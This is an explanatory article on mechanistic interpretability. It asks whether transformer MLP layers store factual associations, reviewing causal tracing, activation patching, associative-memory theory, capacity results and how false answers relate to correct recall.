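# Do middle-layer MLPs store facts? Factual recall, hallucination and the question of a shared mechanism

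## How a language model completes a factual sentence

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", it will usually rate "Seattle" as the most likely next word. The prompt never mentions Seattle, so the model must have learned the link between the tower and the city from its training data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside these networks, have looked for where this link is located. A well-known answer is the feed-forward blocks, or MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), in the middle layers, and people often shorten this to "facts are stored there". The same blocks also run when a model hallucinates, which here means giving a fluent but false answer to a factual prompt. It is therefore an open question whether they hold facts or only associations,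 which are learned links that make one representation raise the probability of another whether or not the matching statement is true.

Most of the direct evidence comes from models with public weights and 1 to 8 billion parameters, such as GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Outside researchers cannot run the same experiments on closed commercial models, and OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5 (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*).

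### From text to prediction

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split differs from model to model. Llama 3.1 70B needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a paper on a browser tool for inspecting models. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 XL is a list of 1,600 numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL), each with an attention block and an MLP. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something to add to it, so that the vector at one token position after layer l is

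h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l−1) is the vector as it left the previous layer, a(l) is the output of the attention block and m(l) is the output of the MLP. The formula appears in this form in the paper from which much of the debate about stored facts starts, by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Writing the sum out over all L layers gives

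h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L)

so the final vector is the token's starting vector plus everything that any block has added at that position. The usual name for this running sum is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel between layers. What one block adds stays available to all later ones unless some later block adds its negative and cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few do.

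After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The model does this at every position, but only the prediction at the last position continues the text. To produce a second token, the model appends the first to the prompt and runs again.

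Attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes weights for that position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from their vectors to the position's own vector. Several heads do this in parallel. A mask excludes later positions, so no information flows from a later word to an earlier one.

The MLP works on one position at a time:

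m(l) = W_proj σ(W_fc x)

The MLP's input x is the vector at that position with the attention output already added, rescaled to a standard size. (GPT-J computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so its x lacks the same layer's attention output.) The matrix W_fc maps x to a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, whose entries are the MLP's neurons. The nonlinear function σ acts on each entry separately and damps the weak or negative ones. W_proj then maps the result back to the original length. Beckmann and Queloz give an idealised example of how an MLP could store a fact. If one neuron responded only to the Golden Gate Bridge, a single large weight in W_proj could add "in San Francisco" to the vector whenever the bridge came up. In practice, they say, features rarely line up with single neurons, and the matrix as a whole has to encode many such associations at once.

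W_fc, W_proj and the matrices inside the attention blocks are weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every prompt. The vectors h, a, m and x are activations, which the model computes anew for each prompt. If the model can be said to store facts, it stores them in its weights, but most experiments observe or alter activations. If an activation at layer 20 contains "Seattle", the weights that supplied that information may belong to any earlier block.

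### Three prompts

Interpretability papers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). Given a prompt with the subject and relation, the model has to predict the object.

| Prompt | Last subject token | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle is in downtown | Needle | Seattle | Correct |
| Barack Obama was born in the city of | Obama | Chicago | False, but linked to Obama |
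| Brenda Johnston was born in the city of | Johnston | Portland | A guess about someone the model does not know |

The Space Needle prompt comes from Meng and colleagues. The other two come from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), who give "Chicago" and "Portland" in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* as examples of what a model may produce, not as measured outputs. Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often occurs near "Chicago" in training text, so they call that answer an associated hallucination. "Portland" is an unassociated hallucination, a false answer that depends mostly on the rest of the prompt and little on the name.

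Much of the research focuses on the last subject token, the final token of the subject's name. Because of the mask, this is the first position that can combine information from the whole name. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) mentions the name Pietro Mennea, which is split into the tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and of these four positions only that of "nea" can draw on all four tokens.

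Because of the causal mask, the vector at "Obama" is the same whether the sentence continues "was born in the city of" or "taught law in the city of". When the relation follows the name, it can't affect what the middle-layer MLPs add at the last subject token. If the model completes both sentences with "Chicago", which is false for the first and true for the second, both answers start from the same subject vector. Whatever makes the model wrong in one case and right in the other must happen at later positions.

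Geva and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J get from the subject to the answer, using only prompts that the models completed correctly. In the step they call enrichment, MLPs in the early layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the last subject token. Meanwhile, information about the relation reaches the last position of the prompt. In the extraction step, attention in the upper layers moves the attribute that fits the relation from the subject's vector to that last position. On this account, the vector at "Needle" might contain "tower" and "1962" as well as "Seattle", and the words "is in downtown" would favour "Seattle".

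### Observing activations and changing them

The logit lens is a simple way to inspect an activation. Normally the unembedding acts only on the final vector h(L). The logit lens applies it to the vector from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, applying the lens at layer 20 to the vector at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third.

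Such readings need care because later layers may override a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model goes on to use may never appear among the top tokens. The method also works much better on some models than on others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. Its readings are hard to interpret partly because different layers may represent the same feature differently. The paper addresses this by training a small translation step for each layer.

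Another common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as whether an answer is correct, from the activations alone. Both the lens and the probe show only correlations. Suppose a probe can predict from the layer-20 vector at "Needle" that the answer will be "Seattle". That vector may produce the answer, or an earlier layer may feed both the vector and the answer by separate routes, which would make the vector a by-product.

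Changing the activation can separate these cases. The standard method is activation patching, which overwrites activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts. The model first runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which gives "Paris", and the experimenter saves the vector at one layer and position. A run on "The Colosseum is in" gives "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the model's own vector at that layer and position with the saved one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the saved vector was enough to bring about that answer in the new context. Causal tracing, the method behind the best-known evidence on stored facts, is a related procedure that damages the input for the prompt's subject and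 restores one state at a time.

The result depends on what the experimenter measures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that the difference between the logits of the right token and a rival is often more informative than the raw probability of one token. To get a score, the experimenter divides the change in that difference by the gap between the two unpatched runs. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it completely reproduced the other run's answer. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1.

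Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out what each kind of evidence supports. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which runs from associations through the effects of interventions to counterfactuals about a single case. A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded from a layer. A successful intervention goes further and shows that changing the activation changes the output under the tested conditions. It does not show that the experimenter has found *the* mechanism, or that the result will hold for other prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists specific problems: a patch may carry over several correlated pieces of information at once, it may put the model into a state that no real text would produce, several circuits may do the same job, and the test prompts may be too narrow. Patching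 also does not establish where a fact is stored. It shows that information passes through a block during a run, but a block can pass on information that its own weights do not contain.

### Two claims about facts and MLPs

The storage claim is that the weights of middle-layer MLPs hold particular facts, which the model reads out. Meng and colleagues propose a precise version, in which each middle-layer MLP takes in a vector representing a subject and returns properties of that subject memorised in training. In their account, the outputs of several layers add up at the last subject token, and attention in the higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could hold a given fact equally well. The location is disputed, since Geva and colleagues emphasise the lower MLPs more and found that attention heads often encode links between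 subjects and attributes in their own weights.

The shared-mechanism claim is that correct and hallucinated answers come from the same internal process. Based on experiments with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, Cheang and colleagues defend this claim for false answers such as "Chicago" but reject it for guesses such as "Portland".

This second claim raises doubt about whether "fact" is the right word for what the weights store. If the process that yields "Seattle" for the Space Needle also yields "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, the weights may hold little more than a link between a name and a city. The link between Obama and Chicago is not false, since he lived and worked there, but the model is wrong to give the city as his birthplace. A shared process does not seem to refute storage by itself, because a database returns wrong entries by the same lookup as right ones and still stores something.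 But if an MLP was active and mattered when the model answered, we can't conclude from that alone that the MLP held a fact matching the answer. Brenda Johnston is the clearest example, because the MLPs produce an output for her name too, even though the model has no fact about her to retrieve.

### Four senses of "the same mechanism"

How much follows from a shared mechanism depends on what "shared mechanism" means, and Joshi and colleagues complain that different papers use "mechanism" for different quantities. A shared mechanism can mean that the same components are active, that the same sequence of steps occurs, that the model uses the same learned associations, or that its internal states cannot be told apart.

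Shared components are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, especially when the components are MLPs. Researchers often summarise how a model does a task by a circuit, the subset of blocks and connections that matters most for the task. In Llama 3.2 3B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components common to the circuits for six tasks, and 14 were MLPs. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found every MLP in every circuit it examined. If MLPs take part in nearly everything, we would expect them to contribute to both true and false answers, whether or not those answers share a mechanism. The circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* were much more specific to the task at the level of single neurons.

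A shared sequence of steps is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared two tasks with no obvious overlap in wording: naming the right person in a sentence and naming the colour of an object. GPT-2 Medium used largely the same process for both, with about 78% of the relevant attention heads in common. Conversely, prompts that look alike, such as the Obama and Johnston prompts, need not be processed in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) built 32 variants of four tasks and found pairs of variants of a single task where neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. It found no such pairs for arithmetic or sequence completion.

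Two completions can use the same components and steps but pass different content through them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studied one task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese and found that the same components carried partly language-specific signals. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) likewise warns that an attention head used in several tasks may give a different output for each. For the question of storage, the most relevant sense of a shared mechanism is therefore a shared learned association. A model could produce both "Seattle" and "Chicago" by enrichment and extraction while relying on separate links in the weights. The two Obama sentences, about his birth and his law teaching, are more likely to share a link because they have the same name and the same answer.

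Researchers usually use probes to test whether internal states can be told apart. Probes are commonly scored by AUROC, which here is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama 3 8B, the probes of Cheang and colleagues scored between 0.58 and 0.69 on associated hallucinations and between 0.91 and 0.93 on unassociated ones. Even the lower range is above 0.5, so the states behind associated hallucinations and correct answers are hard to tell apart but not identical, and a better probe might separate them more reliably.

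## Associative memory: how a layer can return an answer for any input

Researchers who say that MLPs store facts usually mean that an MLP acts as an associative memory, which maps a key vector to a value vector and holds many key-value pairs superposed in the same weights. For the Space Needle, the key would represent the tower at the last token of its name, and the value would raise the score of "Seattle". Every input passes through the same two weight matrices, so the layer returns a vector even for a key that was never stored, whereas a database keeps each entry in its own place and returns nothing when an entry is missing.

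### One neuron as one memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat each neuron as a small memory. (Mor Geva was also first author of the later study of enrichment and extraction.) Leaving out bias terms, the MLP formula becomes a sum over neurons:

m = σ(k_1·x) v_1 + σ(k_2·x) v_2 + … + σ(k_n·x) v_n

Here k_i is row i of W_fc and v_i is column i of W_proj. The dot product k_i·x measures how well the input matches the key, and σ turns that match into a coefficient for the value. Each row works as a pattern detector. When a neuron detects its pattern, it adds the corresponding column, scaled by that coefficient, to the residual stream.

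To see which patterns the neurons detect, Geva and colleagues sampled 10 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. For each of these 160 neurons, they found the 25 beginnings of training sentences that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". Topics were more common in the upper layers, where one neuron responded to text about television shows.

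The values were harder to interpret. The researchers projected each one onto the vocabulary, as the logit lens does, and checked whether its top token matched the word that followed in the neuron's strongest training example. The two matched for almost no neurons in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, still low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The projection may fail in the lower layers, a weakness it shares with the logit lens. Either way, the evidence about what neurons output comes from the upper layers, while the claim about fact storage concerns the middle ones. Many of the clearest cases are also not facts in the ordinary sense. For example, one value in layer 15 favours the word "part", and its neuron responds to phrases such as "owing in large part".

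A single neuron also rarely determines the block's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In every layer, for at least 68% of the inputs, the top token of the block's summed output differed from the top token of every individual neuron's value vector. When the block's top token did match a neuron's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, so very frequent patterns may have their own neurons. For rarer content, including most facts about particular subjects, these results make it more likely that a combination of neurons produces the output.

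### The whole matrix as one memory

Meng and colleagues use an older model, which Kohonen and Anderson published separately in 1972 and in which single neurons need not mean anything. The key is now the full list of neuron activations, k = σ(W_fc x), and the memory is the matrix W_proj. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the columns of V, storing the pairs means finding a matrix W with

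WK ≈ V

The matrix W with the smallest squared error is VK⁺, where K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K, which exists even when K has no inverse. If no key is a weighted sum of the others, W returns every value exactly. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so one layer could return at most 6,400 arbitrary values exactly. It could store more pairs with some error, which is tolerable as long as the right token still scores highest.

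On this view, a link between the Space Needle and Seattle could be spread over thousands of neurons, each of which also contributes to other keys. The algebra gives a formula for inserting a new pair with a small change to W_proj. The editing experiments in a later section are based on this formula.

However, almost any MLP fits this description. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, prove that an MLP can be rewritten as an associative memory over a sample of its own inputs. Let φ(x) be the neuron activations for input x and B the second weight matrix, so that the output is Bφ(x). Take F inputs x_1 to x_F with outputs y_1 to y_F, and let C be the average of φ(x_i)φ(x_i)ᵀ. Define the similarity of two inputs as s(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀC⁻¹φ(z). Then for any new input z,

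(1/F) Σ y_i s(x_i, z) = B C C⁻¹ φ(z) = Bφ(z)

The left side is a sum of stored outputs, weighted by how similar each stored input is to z. The right side is what the MLP computes. The proof requires C to be invertible, but the inputs don't have to express facts and the MLP doesn't have to be trained, so the equation can hold even for an MLP with random weights.

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent, including the matrices inside attention blocks, can be written as a key-value system over its training examples. So being able to describe an MLP as an associative memory is not evidence that it stores facts, or that it stores more of them than attention does. We need experiments to show which associations a block's weights contain and whether the model uses them.

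### A query that matches no stored key

A small calculation shows what such a memory does with an unfamiliar input. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from a real model. Suppose we store two pairs:

- key (1, 0) with the value Seattle = (1, 0)
- key (0, 1) with the value Paris = (0, 1)

Here K and V are both the identity matrix, so W = VK⁺ is the identity as well. If we query the memory with (0.8, 0.6), it returns (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.8 times the Seattle vector plus 0.6 times the Paris vector. To turn this into a prediction, we score each city by its dot product with the output and multiply by 10, which gives logits of 8 and 6. Softmax then assigns Seattle a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, which is a fairly confident answer for a key we never stored.

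We can change this by adding thresholds. Suppose each key has a detector that outputs the amount by which the key's dot product with the query exceeds 0.85, or zero if it doesn't. A perfect match gives an output of 0.15, so we divide by 0.15 to return the stored value at full strength. For the query (0.8, 0.6), both dot products are below the threshold, so the memory returns the zero vector.

| Query | Linear memory | Memory with thresholds |
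|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), stored | Seattle, over 99.9% | Seattle, over 99.9% |
| (0.8, 0.6), not stored | Seattle, 88% | No output, so 50% each |
| (0.9, 0.44), not stored | Seattle, 99% | Seattle, 97% |

A linear memory has no built-in "not found" reply. Unless the stored values happen to cancel out, it returns zero only for a query orthogonal to every stored key. In the example, only the zero vector meets that condition, because the two keys span the whole space. A threshold can supply something like a "not found" reply, but softmax still divides all the probability among the available tokens. Other parts of the language model would then determine the answer, and the model would say "I don't know" only if something raised the scores of those words.

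The last row of the table shows a limit of thresholds. The query (0.9, 0.44) is close enough to the first key to pass, so the memory returns "Seattle" although we never stored that key either. A threshold only tests whether a query resembles a stored key, so a query that passes can still get a false answer.

Real MLPs have some of this behaviour. The nonlinearity damps weak matches, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a learned bias for each neuron in its formula for the block, which can raise or lower that neuron's threshold. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, at least half the neurons in a layer were inactive for a typical input, but hundreds were active, so the block still produced an output.

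### Interference between stored pairs

An associative memory can also give a wrong answer for a key that it does store. This is easiest to see in a Hebbian memory, which adds one term to the weight matrix for each pair:

W = v_1k_1ᵀ + v_2k_2ᵀ + … and therefore Wq = v_1(k_1·q) + v_2(k_2·q) + …

For a query q, each stored value contributes to the output in proportion to the similarity between its key and q. If the keys are orthogonal, querying with a stored key retrieves only that key's value, but if they overlap, other values contribute too.

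Suppose we store (1, 0) with Seattle, and both (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) with Paris. A query with the first key returns one part Seattle and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 parts Paris. With the same scaling as before, Paris gets more than 99% of the probability. A better choice of W would not help, because the second and third keys add up to 1.6 times the first, so any linear memory that scores Paris above Seattle for both of them must do the same for the first. A nonlinear step before the memory can solve the problem. If we replace each key (a, b) with (a², b², ab), none of the three is a weighted sum of the others, and a single matrix can store all the pairs.

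Garcia and colleagues give a general formula for this effect. The margin of the right value v_i over a wrong value v_j is

margin = (v_i − v_j)·v_i s(k_i, k_i) + Σ (v_i − v_j)·v_t s(k_t, k_i)

where the sum runs over all other stored pairs t and s measures how similar two keys are after the nonlinear step. They name the first term signal and the sum cross-talk. In the three-key example, s is the plain dot product, the signal is 1 and the cross-talk is −1.6, so the margin is −0.6 and the memory returns the wrong city.

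The cross-talk is worst when the keys most similar to the query have values that favour the same wrong answer. If a model represented a little-known politician much like a dozen others who were all linked to Chicago, those links could outweigh a weaker link to the right city. Cross-talk could produce a plausible false answer this way, but it isn't needed to explain the Obama example, because the model may have learned the link between his name and Chicago directly.

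Interference can also produce an answer that matches none of the stored pairs. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (Hoover, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that store patterns as minima of an energy landscape and retrieve a memory by moving the query downhill until it reaches a minimum. With the energy function the paper proposes, each pattern affects only the region within a fixed distance of itself. Where several regions overlap, an extra minimum can appear at the average of their patterns, while the original patterns remain retrievable.

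A one-dimensional example shows this. If we store patterns at 0 and 1 and let each affect the landscape up to a distance of 0.7, the landscape has minima at 0, 0.5 and 1. A query at 0.2 moves to the stored pattern at 0, but a query at 0.4 moves to 0.5, where we stored no pattern.

Hoover and colleagues call these extra minima emergent memories. Classical associative memories also produce false minima, but those start to appear when the network stores more patterns than it has capacity for, whereas an emergent memory can appear with only two stored patterns. In tests on random points, emergent memories could outnumber the stored patterns by orders of magnitude. In a test with 40 photographs stored in compressed form, many of the emergent memories decoded into plausible but blurry images.

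In this system, a query far from every pattern retrieves nothing, because the landscape is flat there. The network can recall a stored pattern, return a false mixture, or retrieve nothing, depending on where the query falls. Hoover and colleagues compare the mixtures to hallucinations in language models, but they tested the idea only on synthetic points and small image sets. A transformer's MLP also differs from this network because it computes its output in one pass instead of searching for a minimum.

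A one-pass memory can still give an answer that no stored pair contains. Suppose the vocabulary in the two-key example also includes Lyon, with the vector (0.8, 0.8). The stored keys still return Seattle and Paris, but the query (0.8, 0.6) gives scores of 1.12 for Lyon, 0.8 for Seattle and 0.6 for Paris, so the memory returns Lyon. Geva and colleagues observed a similar effect in a trained model, where the summed output usually favoured a token that none of the individual values ranked first.

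### How many facts fit

Cross-talk grows as a memory fills, which limits how many facts it can hold. Hazy Research, a group at Stanford University, studies this limit by building MLPs with known contents. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) say that an MLP stores a set of facts if, for each key, its output has a higher dot product with the assigned value than with any other value. The assignment can be any function from keys to values, so an MLP that mapped France to Washington would meet the definition as well as one that mapped it to Paris. The definition doesn't specify what the MLP returns for keys outside the set.

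If such a memory must be able to assign any of F values to each of F keys, there are F^F possible assignments, so it needs at least F log₂ F bits. For a million facts, that is about 20 million bits. If each parameter stores a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to F log F.

Dugan and colleagues built the first MLPs to match this growth rate, at least for some sets of vectors. One part of their MLP compresses each key into a short code whose length grows only with log F. A linear part then expands the code into an output that identifies the right value. An earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues needed 5 to 150 times as many parameters.

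The 2026 construction is simpler. Garcia and colleagues fill the first-layer matrices with random numbers and compute the second-layer matrix as a Hebbian sum, without any training. If keys and values are evenly spread in all directions, the smallest margin is at least

1 − c√(F log F / (md))

where m is the number of neurons, d is the length of the vectors and c is a constant. The margin stays positive as long as md is larger than some multiple of F log F. Since the number of weights is proportional to md, the MLP reaches the optimal growth rate. Vectors in real language models are not evenly spread, and crowded keys or values raise the cost. Training still uses parameters better than construction does. The best constructed version needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent on the same task.

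These results also count against the idea of one neuron per fact, which Garcia and colleagues say scales worse than the optimum. A neuron in GPT-2 XL has 3,200 weights, counting its row and its column, and the model has about 307,000 neurons across its 48 layers. Storing one fact per neuron would limit the model to that many facts and use far more weights per fact than the lower bound requires.

Inside a transformer, attention does not give the MLP an exact key. Garcia, Liu and colleagues write in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a post about the same work, that the constructed MLP still finds the right fact if the error in the query stays below a limit proportional to √(d/(F log F)), which shrinks as the number of facts, F, grows. Recall needs some tolerance, but this also means that a different subject whose vector falls within the limit will get the stored subject's answer.

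In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford tested their MLPs in one-layer transformers on an artificial task, in which the model had to find a key among meaningless tokens and output its value. They removed the residual connections and froze some of the attention matrices to make the transformer use the MLP, because otherwise, they explain, the attention weights could also have stored the facts. The experiments show that an MLP can hold facts and that a transformer can learn to use them. But the researchers chose where the facts would be stored, and they leave it to future work to extend their analysis to the MLPs of pretrained models.

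Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the storage capacity of language models they trained from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave six attributes, such as a birth date and an employer, and the largest datasets covered 20 million people. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models of many sizes reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 presentations of each fact, and GPT-2 models reached about 1 bit per parameter after 100. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain. When the training data had seven parts of text without useful facts to one part of useful text, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much as they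 did without the added text.

For models trained on ordinary text, the evidence is less direct. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested a wide range of models on 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity. Across the 93 models with public weights, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation. This fits the idea that facts take up space in the weights, but it does not show which weights they occupy.

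Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models with smaller MLPs or none. After training on each fact 1,000 times, even the models without MLPs stored close to 2 bits per parameter. A model without MLPs can therefore store facts in its attention and other weights about as efficiently as a model with them. Capacity measurements cannot show where a model with both attention and MLPs stores its facts.

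## What activation experiments show about where facts are recalled

The case for middle-layer MLPs as the source of facts rests mainly on experiments that change a trained model's activations while it answers. The best known are the causal tracing experiments that Meng and colleagues ran on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing compares three runs of the model on one prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown".

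1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves all its activations. The right answer, "Seattle", has probability P[o].
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, so the model loses some of the information about which subject it is reading. The probability of "Seattle" falls to P*[o].
3. In the corrupted run with restoration, the experimenter adds the noise again but puts back one saved vector h, at one layer and one position, and lets the model finish. The probability is now P*,h[o].

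Two differences summarise the result. The total effect is the damage done by the noise, and the indirect effect is the part that one restored vector repairs:

TE = P[o] − P*[o]

IE(h) = P*,h[o] − P*[o]

Suppose noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 60% to 10%, and restoring one vector raises it to 40%. The total effect is then 50 percentage points, and the indirect effect of that vector is 30.

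Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 factual statements. They set the standard deviation of the noise to three times that of the model's token vectors and repeated each prompt with ten noise samples. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring single vectors had a large effect at the last subject token in the middle layers and at the end of the prompt in the last layers. The second effect is no surprise, because the model makes its prediction there. To see which blocks were responsible, the researchers then restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs.

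| What they restored | Position | Centre of the peak | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual-stream vector | Last subject token | Layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs of ten layers | Last subject token | Layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last subject token | Not given | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last token of the prompt | Layer 32 | About 8 points |

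Restoring a single vector at the last subject token thus reversed nearly half the average damage. MLPs had about four times the effect of attention at that position, while attention had a large effect at the end of the prompt. This fits the account of enrichment followed by extraction.

### Cutting the MLPs out of the path

Restoring the vector at layer 15 doesn't show whether it already contains the information needed for the answer or whether later MLPs still have to add it. To distinguish these cases, Meng and colleagues restored a vector as before but held the MLP outputs at the last subject token to their values from the corrupted run. The restored vector could still pass through the residual stream and be read by attention, but it could no longer change the MLP outputs at that position.

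With the MLPs frozen, restoring a vector from the lowest layers had almost no effect, but restoring one from a higher layer worked nearly as well as it had without freezing. Freezing attention instead produced no such transition. It seems that a vector from a low layer identifies the subject but is of little use until MLPs have processed it, and that they have done most of this processing by the upper-middle layers. The researchers put the transition in GPT-2 XL at about layer 18.

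In a second paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Freezing the MLPs again removed much of the effect of restoring low layers, but it made less difference after layer 8. They chose layers 3 to 8 as the critical range. These layers are all in the first third of the model, and layer 18 of GPT-2 XL is nearly two fifths of the way up, so "middle layers" is a loose description.

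The freezing test shows that the answer depends on the MLP outputs, so they are unlikely to be mere by-products. It doesn't show what they contribute. They might add "Seattle" itself, or they might turn the tokens of a name into a form that attention heads can map to "Seattle" with their own weights.

### The localisation hypothesis

Meng and colleagues base their storage claim on these results. They claim that recall takes place in the MLPs of a specific range of middle layers, at the last subject token. They also conjecture that any MLP in this range could store a given fact equally well, drawing on earlier work in which changing the order of a transformer's layers had very little effect on its behaviour. They infer that the choice and arrangement of layers within the range have no further special role.

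The design supports some parts of this hypothesis better than others, because GPT-2 XL answered all 1,000 prompts correctly. The researchers let the model continue factual sentences and kept those where it named the right object before any other capitalised word. The experiment therefore had no false answers to compare with the true ones. If false answers produced the same traces, the pattern would reflect how a model uses a subject's name, and would not be specific to facts. The sections below discuss later work that traced false answers, guesses and grammatical agreement.

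The figure of 6.6 points comes from restoring MLP outputs in ten neighbouring layers at a time, over a fifth of the model, because restoring a single MLP's output generally had a negligible effect. The researchers concluded that the decisive information accumulates across layers. The traces can show that MLPs in a broad band matter together, but they can't identify which layer holds a particular fact, and they don't test whether any one layer could hold it alone.

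Individual prompts often differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive MLP activity was at "Windows", the first token. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, it was at "Mitsubishi", and restoring the vector at "Electric" did little. When the model correctly named the place where Madame de Montesson died, the important token was "Madame". That looks more like a guess from a French title than recall of a fact about her. In another case, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and GPT-2 XL seemed to guess "piano" from the word "performing" in the prompt.

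Averages across prompts also suggest this variation. When the researchers picked the best ten-layer window separately for each prompt, restoring MLP outputs raised the average probability of the right answer to 23.6%, close to the 27.0% in the clean run. The best window at a fixed location, the last subject token, raised it only to 15.0%. Some of this gap must come from picking the maximum of many noisy values, but the examples suggest that the decisive location does vary from prompt to prompt.

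Meng and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the details of the method. When they also added noise to the token after the subject, the effects were somewhat smaller but still peaked at the last subject token. The pattern also held when they drew the noise from a uniform distribution or matched it to the mean and covariance of real token vectors. Much weaker noise disrupted the model too little for them to measure the effect of restoring a vector. They found similar patterns in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, though attention in the first layers had a more visible role in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. They suggest that attention weights may play a larger part in storing facts in those two models.

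These checks suggest that the average pattern is not just an artefact of one kind of noise or one model. They do not show whether it depends on the choice of prompts, since every version of the experiment used facts that the model got right.

### Enrichment and extraction

Causal tracing shows that processing at the subject and later at the end of the prompt is important. Geva and colleagues studied how information gets from one to the other, using about 1,200 correctly completed prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their main tool, attention knockout, prevents one position from attending to another by setting the attention score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in only one layer could pass through the next.

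Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the other words, which express the relation, reduced the probability by 35% to 45% and had the largest effect in earlier layers. So the last position receives information about the relation before information about the subject, even in prompts that mention the two in a different order.

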